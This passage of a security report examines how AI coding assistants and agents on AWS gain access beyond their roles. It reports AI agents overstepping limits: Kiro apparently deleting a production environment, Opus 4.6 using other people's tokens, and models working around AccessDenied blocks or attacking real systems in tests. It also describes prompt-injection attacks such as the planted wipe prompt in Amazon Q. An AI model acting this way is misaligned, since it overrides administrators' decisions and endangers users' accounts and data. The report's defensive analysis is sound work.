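| Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker can refine a text against one model and send it to an assistant only once it works. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with a text like that has a much better than average chance of succeeding on the first attempt, and companies that use the same model may all be vulnerable to it at once.

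The chance that an injected instruction succeeds also depends on when the assistant reads it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the success rate against GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was 60% at the first position in a sequence of tool calls, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and zero at the fourth and fifth. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 trials at each position, but the drop from the first position to the last is large.

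### The prompt planted in Amazon Q in July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AWS coding assistant that developers install as an editor extension. In July 2025 AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which contained code from an outsider. Red Hot Cyber, citing the news site 404 Media, dates the attacker's first proposed change to late June, the malicious code to 13 July and the release to 17 July.

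The attacker got in through the build system. AWS used CodeBuild, its service for compiling and testing software, on the extension's public repository. AWS's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (2025) explains that an outsider could propose a change containing code that extracted the repository's access token from memory when CodeBuild automatically ran it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the attacker used this token, which had more permissions than it needed, to commit code directly to the repository, and that the release process then included the code automatically. The privilege escalation that took place was from proposing changes to committing them, and it did not involve a language model.

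The planted code was meant to start Q Developer's command-line assistant with a prompt to delete local files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. SC Media adds that the assistant was to delete the cloud resources with the AWS command-line tools. This put the developer's own identity at risk, including any AWS user or role whose credentials those tools could find.

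AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from working, so the code changed nothing in any service or customer environment. The attacker told 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, to test whether Amazon would admit to poor security. The syntax error is consistent with that claim but does not prove it. The extension had more than 950,000 installations, but that figure covers all versions, not just 1.84.0.

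AWS revoked and replaced the exposed credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It also added protection to CodeBuild against this kind of memory extraction. AWS warns that code in a build can still access anything the build environment can. It advises customers not to automatically build changes from untrusted contributors, and to replace any token with write access to the repository that they have used for such builds. Kevin McLaughlin, writing for The Information, criticised how AWS disclosed the incident.

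This was an attack on the software supply chain that used a prompt as its payload. The prompt would have come from the assistant's own extension, so training a model to distrust text in files would have helped little. A narrower AWS role on the developer's machine would have reduced the damage to cloud resources, wherever the prompt came from.

### Tool configuration loaded from an opened workspace

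Hostile text can also change an assistant's settings. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes flaws that outside researchers reported. In one, injected instructions could use the settings files for Kiro or its MCP servers to run code without the developer's approval. AWS fixed this in August 2025 by requiring confirmation when Kiro is in supervised mode. It had already added confirmations to Q Developer in July for commands that an injected prompt could misuse to run code or leak data.

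CVE-2026-12957 is a publicly disclosed security flaw in the Q Developer extension for VS Code. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that the extension automatically read a list of MCP servers from the project folder. An MCP server can run as a program on the developer's machine, and the list specifies the command that starts it. Anyone who could add a file to a repository could therefore choose a program for the extension to run, without having to influence a model. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* (2026) says this happened when a developer opened the folder and activated Amazon Q.

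The program inherited the developer's full environment, the settings that a computer passes to the programs it starts. For someone working on AWS, these often include the access key and session token of their current user or role. In Wiz's test, a program from a hostile repository used those credentials to ask AWS which identity was signed in, then sent the answer to an outside address. This showed that an attacker could act as the developer. The test did not involve switching to another role, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that an attacker could create lasting access or move towards production systems if the developer's cloud permissions allowed it.

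AWS and Wiz disagree about how much the developer had to approve. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the developer had to trust the workspace when prompted. Wiz reports that no prompt or workspace trust check stopped the servers from starting. Even if AWS is right, the developer approved a whole folder and may not have known it contained a command for the assistant to run.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, AWS deployed a fix on 12 May, and Wiz published its findings on 26 June. No known harm followed. CIRCL's record *CVE-2026-12957 (GCVE-0-2026-12957)* includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none", meaning that CISA knew of no attacks when it assessed the flaw. This does not prove that none took place.

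The flaw was in Language Servers for AWS, which Q Developer's plugins for VS Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio all include. Version 1.65.0 fixed it by warning developers about an untrusted server and letting them reject the command. AWS recommends version 1.69.0, which also fixes a separate flaw involving links to files outside the workspace. The software normally updates itself, but AWS offers no workaround, so companies that block automatic updates have to install the new version themselves.

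A developer can still approve a hostile server by mistake, so Wiz also recommends that tools pass each program only the settings it needs. If a server that formats code never receives AWS credentials through its environment, an attacker who controls it cannot take them from there. Wiz lists similar flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, so the problem is not specific to AWS's assistant.

### No public case of an assistant taking a stronger role for an outsider

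No public case appears to show an outsider getting a production assistant to assume a stronger cloud role than it already had. Both Amazon Q cases put the developer's existing identity at risk. In the first, the planted prompt never reached the assistant, and in the second, a program could use the developer's credentials without a model deciding to do so. In Sysdig's case, the intruder did not act through an assistant belonging to the victim.

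The 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found are similarly limited, in that none of the descriptions mentions assuming a cloud role. Nineteen sought secrets that the agent could already read, such as its GitHub token. Sixteen tried to get the agent to do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to falsify its verdict on an issue or proposed change. AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) describes another way to expose existing credentials. An outsider could use prompt injection to get an MCP server to send the login details for a message broker, a service that passes messages between programs, to an address the outsider chose.

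Attackers probably seldom need a stronger role. A developer's credentials may already let an attacker read customer data or delete a production database, and assuming another role would add a step that can fail. Assistants can exceed their intended scope with no attacker involved, so an unexpected role change is not by itself evidence of an injection.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened. Nakibly and Babo searched only one platform for hidden text, and their replay could not show what the agents had done on the projects' own systems. In an AWS account, CloudTrail would record the AssumeRole call under the assistant's role or the developer's, but not the text that prompted it. Investigators might be unable to tell whether the call came from an injected instruction or a mistake unless the company had also kept the assistant's input.

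## Excess access without an attacker

An assistant can exceed its intended access even when everything it reads is harmless. Sometimes its role includes extra permissions that nobody has noticed. In other cases, the role is narrow and AWS refuses a request, but the assistant finishes the task with credentials or permissions that nobody meant it to use. The best-known example of an overly broad role comes from Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting about it. Most of the evidence on refused requests comes from AI developers' tests and internal use.

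### The Kiro incident of December 2025

On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the coding assistant that AWS sells, make changes to a live AWS system in mid-December. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources that the system ran on. A 13-hour interruption followed, mainly affecting China. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*.

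Deleting and rebuilding a system is a normal way to clear a fault in a test environment, where nobody depends on it. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the misconfigured role could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

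The two accounts largely agree on the month, the place and the service. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The accounts disagree mainly about how much the agent's choice of action mattered.

#### The role and the missing confirmation

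Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the AI tools had operator-level permissions. Both descriptions fit an assistant that inherited a role and used the permissions the role already had. Nothing on the public record shows Kiro assuming a new role, finding someone else's credentials or editing a policy.

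Amazon has not said what was wrong with the role. Its permissions policy may have allowed too much, or its trust policy may have let in an engineer who should not have had the role. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

An overly broad role would explain why a deletion could succeed, but not why nobody stopped it. Amazon said that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action. This confirmation is separate from the IAM role, which determines whether AWS accepts a request once Kiro sends it. The engineer may have approved the action without realising what it would do, or may have turned the confirmations off, but the published accounts do not establish which.

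#### The disputed second incident

Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer had been involved in an earlier outage of a different system. According to Jacobs, Amazon responded that this second incident had not affected any customer-facing service and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon's published reply went further, calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

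These statements are compatible if something went wrong in an internal system, or in a part of Amazon outside AWS, but Amazon has not explained the difference. No public account describes the identity or permissions that Q Developer was using, so even if the incident took place, it is not evidence that an assistant had excess access.

People also sometimes confuse the Kiro incident with several failures on Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that, according to Amazon, AWS was not involved and only one of those failures involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so the agent's own permissions were not the problem.

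#### Peer review after the incident

After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. Jacobs adds that it gave staff more training in using AI tools. A second person might have questioned the deletion, but peer review does not change the role's permissions. Amazon mentioned "numerous safeguards" without saying whether it had narrowed the role, though it probably had.

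The new rule for production access is separate from one reported in Amazon's retail business. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says that junior and mid-level engineers there now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg reports that Amazon denies introducing such a requirement.

### After a refused request

An assistant that inherits a broad role can do damage without AWS refusing any of its requests. A narrower role prevents that damage, but AWS will then refuse some requests, and the outcome depends on how the assistant responds. Suppose an assistant on a developer's machine is preparing a website release, and AWS refuses its request to read a settings file. The assistant can stop and report the problem, or use a copy of the file it already has permission to read. It may also have several ways to get around the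 refusal.

| Way around the refusal | Identity behind the next request | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Use another credential on the machine | The owner of that credential | Keys or tokens that the assistant can read |
| Assume another role | A session of the other role | A trust policy that admits the assistant and, in most cases, permission to make the call |
| Change code that runs under another role | The other execution role | Permission to edit the code, and something that runs it |
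| Ask the user for a broader policy | The same role, with more permissions | A user who can edit the policy and agrees to do so |

If an assistant uses another credential, the log may show no AssumeRole call, only requests under the name of the credential's owner. A colleague whose keys were left on a shared machine could appear to have made a change that the assistant made. Requesting a broader policy is more transparent because a person decides whether to grant it. But that person may be in a hurry, and the added permissions usually remain after the task ends.

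An assistant may be denied access by mistake or on purpose. An administrator may have forgotten that the release process needs the settings file, or may have excluded the file because it contains passwords. An "access denied" message with no explanation looks the same in both cases, so an assistant that works around every denial to finish its task will sometimes correct a harmless oversight and sometimes override the administrator's decision.

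#### Why a bare refusal encourages wildcard permissions

In an AWS policy, an asterisk is a wildcard that can stand for every action or every resource. A policy that uses it for both gives a role every permission in the account, except those that a denial or an organisation-wide limit removes.

Suppose the settings file is encrypted. A role needs permission to read the file and permission to use the encryption key, and the assistant's role has neither. The developer sees "access denied", adds permission to read the file and tries again. She gets the same message, this time because the role can't use the key. Her first change was correct, but it seems to have done nothing. A wildcard would grant both permissions at once.

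Adding only the permissions a role needs can take longer than granting a wildcard, and the difference grows with the number of missing permissions. If a release needs eight permissions that the role lacks, and each attempt stops at the first one missing, adding them one at a time takes eight rounds of editing and retrying. At ten minutes a round, that is 80 minutes, compared with ten for a wildcard. The release succeeds either way, and nothing in the result shows that the wildcard policy is too broad.

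A model that proposes policies gets the same feedback as the developer. A narrow policy that omits one needed permission produces an error, while an excessive one works. However, a wildcard does not fix a refusal caused by an explicit denial, and it may stay in the policy because nobody remembers to remove it.

An access-denied error that includes the missing action and the resource makes it much quicker to grant only the missing permission, and some tools can turn that information into a policy. There is little direct evidence that models choose broad permissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model occasionally used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. It gives no rate and does not state whether any case involved a cloud policy.

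### Evidence that models use access they were not given

The same document describes two cases in which Opus 4.6 used credentials without permission. Anthropic's staff had used pre-release versions of the model in their own work and reported hundreds of observations. In one case, a user asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, but the model was not signed in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it identified as someone else's, and used it without asking the user to sign in.

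In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do this. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer it was running on, and used the token to question a chatbot in a public channel from the user's account. Anthropic notes that it had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that machine. The user may therefore have accepted that the model could read the token, but she had not asked it to post under her name.

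Neither case involved a cloud role, but both resemble the first row of the table because a token, like an AWS access key, works for whoever holds it. Both also arose during ordinary engineering, not in a test designed to elicit such behavior. In another case, which is closer to the Kiro account, the model treated a process it had started as broken and shut down all of the user's processes on that system.

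Anthropic also had an older model monitor about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions during internal coding work. The monitoring found occasional incidents of the same kinds, but Anthropic did not publish a count. In a separate set of more than 100 simulated coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor about destructive actions, including deleting stored data.

#### Rates in OpenAI's tests

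OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how models respond to being blocked. Each run is set in a simulated workplace and starts just after the model has hit a barrier, such as an AccessDenied error or a content restriction. The model fails if it looks for a workaround that violates the spirit of the restriction. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the system-level safeguards that it says would plausibly have stopped many of the workarounds.

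A related test used Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex in which a second model can block a command. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. Auto-review's block message includes the reason for the decision and an instruction not to attempt similar actions, which may be why Sol failed much less often than when it met barriers such as AccessDenied errors. But the tests used different tasks and definitions of failure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

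The rate also depends on how often the model encounters a barrier during a test. OpenAI tested the same models on office tasks that were deliberately confusing but always had a safe way to finish. In those tasks, Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.4% of cases and Astra in none. The 64% figure therefore describes what happened after a refusal in situations OpenAI selected for the test, not how often Sol misbehaves across all its work.

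OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to get closer to real use. Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated jobs broader permissions than they needed. OpenAI describes the prevalence as very low. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI detected these cases by examining the model's written reasoning, so it could have missed any that the reasoning did not reveal.

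#### Out-of-scope actions in UK government tests

On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack compromises software in order to reach the people who use it.

OpenAI's own results are more favourable to Astra than the independent findings. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test system. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. This result is compatible with the independent findings, because a model can learn to avoid one type of forbidden shortcut and still take another. OpenAI cautions that a zero rate in its test does not mean Astra will respect every limit on its authority. Socket's *GPT-6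 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card describes them.

In an earlier exercise, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, where their task was to find protected data. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and Sol took the rest. The task instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI's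 account of the exercise. AISI had also disabled Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous hacking activity.

#### How far the results apply to cloud work

AISI's results are a poor guide to how often a cloud assistant will exceed its task, because AISI told its agents to attack rather than to do ordinary work such as updating a server. Companies also normally use models with their safeguards on. The AccessDenied test is closer to cloud work, but its rate covers only what happens after an assistant meets a barrier, and mostly concerns minor matters.

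The behaviour may carry over to cloud work better than the rates do. Opus 4.6 found and used stray tokens during routine software work, and developers' machines often contain cloud credentials too. Whether this leads to privilege escalation on AWS depends on which credentials and roles the assistant can reach. If the only credentials belong to a narrow role that cannot be used to gain another, a persistent assistant will have more requests denied but gain no further access.

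### User error or a risk of its own

Amazon's argument that the Kiro incident was an ordinary access-control failure has a sound technical basis. IAM evaluates a deletion request the same way whether it comes from a person, a script or an agent, so a role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped all of them. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much production access without peer review, "AI or not". Conventional automation can also do much more damage. Engadget reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo.

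Amazon took the same position on the March failures. In a public statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said its systems had allowed a user error to have "broader impact than it should have". This reasonably describes weak safeguards but does not explain why the error happened.

The comparison with "any developer tool" is less convincing. A script deletes an environment only if someone has written that instruction, and a reviewer can find it beforehand. An engineer can choose to delete one but will often know who depends on it. An agent can delete one while working on a task that did not mention deleting anything. A role that has been too broad for years without causing trouble can therefore become dangerous when an agent starts using it.

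Harm occurs only if the role allows a damaging action, a person or program attempts it, and nobody stops it in time. Access controls determine the first condition, while autonomy affects the other two. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers attempt a destructive repair once in 10,000 tasks and an agent does so once in 2,000. If the agent also performs ten times as many tasks, it will make 50 times as many attempts under the same misconfigured role. People also have less chance to intervene when an agent works without confirmation. No published figures establish the real ratio, and a careful agent could be safer than a tired engineer.

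The Kiro incident is weak evidence for either side, because the internal report is secret and Amazon has not described what the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) classifies AI as the main cause, but a machine assigned that label, and the entry's description treats both accounts as unconfirmed. How assistants behave after a refusal is stronger evidence that autonomy adds a risk. Narrowing one role is enough to prevent a deletion like the one attributed to Kiro, but if an assistant looks for other credentials when AWS refuses a request, every identity it can reach must be narrowed too.

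## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: code interpreters, default roles and exposed credentials

An agent that runs in the cloud may be able to use several roles besides its own, even if it finds no exposed keys. The best-documented examples come from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at four security companies showed how someone who controlled one agent, or who had permission to use one of its tools, could gain the permissions of another identity. None of the published accounts describes an attack on a real customer.

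### Which role each part runs under

AgentCore's runtime hosts the customer's agent and runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine isolated from other sessions. Besides the code interpreter, the platform offers a memory service, which stores past conversations and what the agent has learned about its users. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* identifies the parts of the platform that can have an execution role.

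| Part | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Hosts the customer's agent | Must have an execution role |
| Harness | Runs a ready-made agent on top of the runtime | Must have an execution role |
| Code interpreter | Runs code that a caller submits | Can have an execution role of its own |
| Custom browser | Lets an agent operate web pages | Can have an execution role of its own |
| Memory | Stores conversations and learned facts | Agents read and write it with their own roles' permissions |

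AWS supplies a ready-made code interpreter that has no credentials. To let an interpreter read stored files, a customer can create a custom one and attach an execution role to it. That role is separate from the agent's and may have permissions that the agent lacks.

A program in the microVM gets the execution role's temporary credentials by querying a metadata service at an internal address. AWS's ordinary virtual servers have worked this way for years. The service returns the credentials to any program in the microVM, so an attacker who manages to run code there can get them and use the role's permissions.

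### Acting with a code interpreter's role

AWS released a preview of AgentCore in July 2025. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* reports that in this preview, when a customer gives a custom interpreter an execution role, anyone with permission to start a session and invoke the interpreter can run code with that role's permissions. A developer can call the interpreter directly, without going through an agent, and so can a coding assistant that uses her credentials.

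Suppose a support agent's role cannot read payroll files but can invoke every interpreter in the account, and the finance team has an interpreter whose role can read those files. AWS first checks whether the support agent may invoke the interpreter, then whether the interpreter's role may read the files, and both checks pass. AWS never checks whether the support agent may read payroll files, because the storage request comes from the interpreter.

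The trust policy on the interpreter's role doesn't stop a caller from using the role's permissions, because it lists the AgentCore service and the caller never assumes the role. Administrators used to Lambda can miss this, since permission to invoke a Lambda function lets a caller run only the code that its developers put there, while permission to invoke an interpreter is enough for callers to run their own code with the role's permissions.

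Sonrai Security first demonstrated this on an interpreter with access to the public internet. In sandbox mode, an interpreter can reach storage but few other AWS services. Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in this mode could obtain the role's temporary credentials and return them to the caller, who could then use them from another computer, where the interpreter's network limits do not apply. Sonrai got around an AWS filter that blocked some attempts to read the credentials.

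AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour, and that customers are responsible for the roles they attach and the sessions they allow. It also published a documentation page on how AgentCore handles credentials. AWS took a similar position on another report about the sandbox's isolation, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). BeyondTrust's mapping, which includes a log record from May 2026, still lists the interpreter among the ways to gain a role, so customers should treat this access as part of how the service works.

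The simplest fix is to create the interpreter without a role if its code doesn't need AWS. If it does, the company can limit both the role's permissions and the principals that may invoke the interpreter. Sonrai wanted to restrict who could invoke it with a resource policy, a rule attached to the interpreter, but AgentCore did not support such policies at the time. The alternative was an organisation-wide policy that denied access to everyone except the approved agent, but an ordinary developer usually cannot set one up. For work that follows a predictable pattern, Sonrai recommends a Lambda function that performs fixed operations and accepts only parameters from the agent.

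#### The same problem in the runtime

BeyondTrust found that a different permission, bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, lets a caller run commands with full control of a hosted agent's microVM and from there obtain the execution role's credentials. The invoke permission gives a caller equivalent access to an interpreter. The commands do not pass through the agent's model, so neither the model's refusals nor filters on its input can block them.

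The permission works only on runtimes that authenticate callers through IAM, not on those that require a signed token from a sign-in service. AWS recommends withholding it from principals that do not need to run commands directly. However, according to BeyondTrust, AWS's ready-made policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess includes it. AWS tells developers in its guide to the AgentCore starter toolkit that they need this policy. A coding assistant that uses such a developer's credentials can therefore act with the roles of hosted agents that the developer only meant to deploy.

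In both cases, a caller who can also create AgentCore resources and pass roles to them is not limited to the roles already in use. BeyondTrust thinks most accidental escalation paths come from granting iam:PassRole more widely than deployment requires, but it gives no figures.

### The starter toolkit's account-wide role

The starter toolkit automates the deployment of an agent. It creates the runtime, a memory store and a repository for the agent's container image, which is a packaged copy of the agent's code and the files it needs. If the developer doesn't choose an execution role, the toolkit creates that too. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that the generated role applied several permissions to every matching resource in the account. An agent with this role could:

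- read and change the memory of every other agent
- download any container image, including those of programs unrelated to agents
- run code in any code interpreter
- invoke any other agent

Unit 42 called this combination "Agent God Mode". The role gave an agent access to almost everything the other agents had, but the name exaggerates, because the role did not make the agent an administrator of the account.

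The attack starts with control of one agent, which an outsider might gain through prompt injection. Unit 42 used such an agent's role to download a second agent's container image. The role already allowed access to the second agent's memory, but a caller also needed the memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess but was in the image. With it, an attacker could read the second agent's conversations or plant false information in them.

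The toolkit derives each role's name from the region and the agent's name, so different agents get different roles. These roles did not isolate the agents because they all carried the same account-wide permissions. Every agent could directly reach every other agent's data. Ten agents would have 90 one-way access paths between them, and an administrator who reviewed one agent's role would not see that the nine other roles also gave access to that agent's memory.

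Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, repeated the attack for Mitigant, a company that sells attack simulations. The simulation creates two agents, gives one of them the wildcard role and uses it to attack the other through all four sets of permissions. The attack takes less than a minute once both agents are running. Torkura attached the role during set-up, so the test confirms what the permissions allow but not what the toolkit was generating in June 2026.

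Torkura also distinguishes the effects of the four permissions. Running code in another interpreter raises an agent's privileges only if the account contains an interpreter with a stronger role. Access to memory causes harm even without such a role, because planted text can influence the other agent's replies in later sessions and remains in the memory store after an administrator has corrected the permissions. A company that finds an attacker has used this role therefore needs to check its agents' memory stores as well as their roles' permissions.

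Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025. On 28 January 2026, AWS agreed that the generated roles did not follow least privilege and said they "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing, but did not announce narrower default permissions at that stage.

#### Whether the default is still broad

A June 2026 copy of AWS's toolkit guide still listed a broad execution role. The role allowed an agent to download images from every repository in the account's region and to call every foundation model on Bedrock, as well as the account's own Bedrock resources. It was narrower than the role Unit 42 had found because it included no permissions over memory, code interpreters or other agents, but it still contained the image permission that had exposed the memory identifier. For production, the guide recommended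 limiting the role to the agent's own repository and to named models.

AWS addressed the excess permissions in September 2026, according to SC Media. Le Fil IA's *Un seul prompt a suffi à détourner tous les agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, says that AWS significantly tightened the defaults. Neither account lists the permissions AWS removed. The default was broad in June and has been narrower since September, but no published policy shows that an agent can now reach only its own resources.

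A new default may not change roles that already exist in customers' accounts. Administrators can look for roles whose names begin with the toolkit's prefix, AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime, and compare their permissions with what each agent needs. AWS now recommends the AgentCore CLI instead of the toolkit for new projects.

The guide's policy for developers limits iam:PassRole to roles with a certain prefix, but it also allows developers to create roles with that prefix and attach any policies to them. A developer could give one of these roles administrator permissions and run an agent under it. Without a separate cap on such roles' permissions, an assistant with the developer's credentials could gain administrator access in a few steps.

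### An agent's credentials and an older metadata service

Unit 42's attack required control of an agent but did not include a way for an outsider to gain it. Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, described one way, using a set of flaws that it called AgentCorruption. It published the findings on 8 October 2026 alongside a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026).

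The researchers started with a publicly available agent that had a tool for fetching web pages. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), another machine-written summary of The Decoder's article, says the agent was built with Strands, an open-source framework. A single prompt got the agent to point its web tool at the metadata service and reveal its own temporary credentials. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a program to send a request from inside a network that the outsider cannot enter.

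It worked because AgentCore used an older version of the metadata service, which answers the kind of simple request any web tool makes. The newer version requires the caller to first get a session token through a different type of request, which a tool that only fetches pages usually can't make.

The leaked credentials gave an attacker the agent's permissions. The default execution role made the leak much worse because it allowed read, write and delete access to the other agents in the same account and region. The attacker could download their code, invoke them, read private conversations and change their long-term memory. The attack did not cross from one customer's account to another's, although some headlines refer to all the agents in an AWS region.

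| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's broad role to AWS |
| December 2025 | Zenity reports the exposed credentials and excess permissions |
| By February 2026 | AWS moves AgentCore to the newer metadata service |
| April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| September 2026 | AWS addresses the excess permissions |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes its findings |

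AWS closed the easier way to obtain credentials within about two months of Zenity's report, but the broad permissions remained for about seven more months. SC Media says that AgentCore has used only the newer metadata service since February. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore runtime* instead describes this restriction as a setting that customers turn on for each runtime and that the AgentCore console does not display. Both accounts can be true if AWS changed the default only for new runtimes. Customers with older runtimes should check the setting.

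Moving to the newer service stops a simple web tool from reading the credentials, but a program running inside the microVM can still request a token and read them. BeyondTrust did this on all four parts of AgentCore that can have a role, with the newer service in place. The September change to the permissions is the more important of AWS's two fixes because it reduces what an attacker can do with an agent's credentials, however they were obtained.

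### Two flaws in the Python SDK

Zenity's and Sonrai's attacks both depend on how a customer has configured AgentCore. BeyondTrust, by contrast, found ordinary programming errors in AWS's Python software development kit (SDK), which many developers use to build agents on the platform. The SDK's function for installing software packages in a code interpreter inserted the requested package names into a system command without checking them properly, so a specially written name could add further commands.

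AWS fixed the first flaw in June 2026 by replacing a list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule for valid names. BeyondTrust found a way past the new rule, and AWS issued another fix in July. The versions below come from AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). Severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| | CVE-2026-12530 | CVE-2026-16796 |
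|---|---|---|
| AWS's bulletin | 17 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Affected versions | 1.1.3 up to, but not including, 1.6.1 | All versions before 1.18.1 |
| Fixed in | 1.6.1 | 1.18.1 |
| Severity, CVSS 3.1 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Severity, CVSS 4.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

A customer who upgraded to version 1.6.1 in June was therefore still exposed and needed to upgrade again. *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gives the same scores and fixed version for the later flaw.

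BeyondTrust published a technical account on 28 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker could obtain AWS credentials only if three conditions held:

1. Text that the attacker could influence reached the package installation function.
2. The application used a vulnerable version of the SDK.
3. The application used a custom code interpreter with an execution role attached.

The first condition is easier to meet with an agent than with a conventional program. An agent may choose packages after reading a web page, or install whatever a repository's dependency file lists, and an outsider can write the page or the file. The third condition determines whether the flaw leads to privilege escalation, because an attacker could run commands in an interpreter without a role but would find no AWS credentials there. The interpreter in BeyondTrust's test had a role, and the researchers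 read the role's temporary credentials without breaking the microVM's isolation.

The severity score is a poor guide to the damage a particular customer could suffer, because it is the same whether the interpreter's role can read one harmless file or every database in the account. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) reproduces the ratings behind the score of 8.4, which are high for possible harm to the affected component and none for harm to other systems. Yet an interpreter's role may be able to read or delete data in other AWS services.

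Customers have to install the fix themselves, because the SDK is part of their own applications. AWS advises those who cannot upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function. In its June bulletin, AWS recommends allowing only packages on a fixed, approved list. BeyondTrust adds that interpreters should have no role unless their code needs one. Leaving out the role would have prevented the credential theft in both cases, even before anyone knew of the flaws.

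### Design behaviour, unsafe default or software defect

The four findings have similar consequences but call for different responses.

| Finding | Precondition | Permission or flaw at fault | Demonstrated result | AWS's response | Latest known state | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonrai Security, code interpreter | A custom interpreter with an execution role | Permission to invoke the interpreter | Caller acted with the interpreter's role | Called credential access expected and added documentation | Behaviour remains; customers must restrict callers and roles | Design behaviour |
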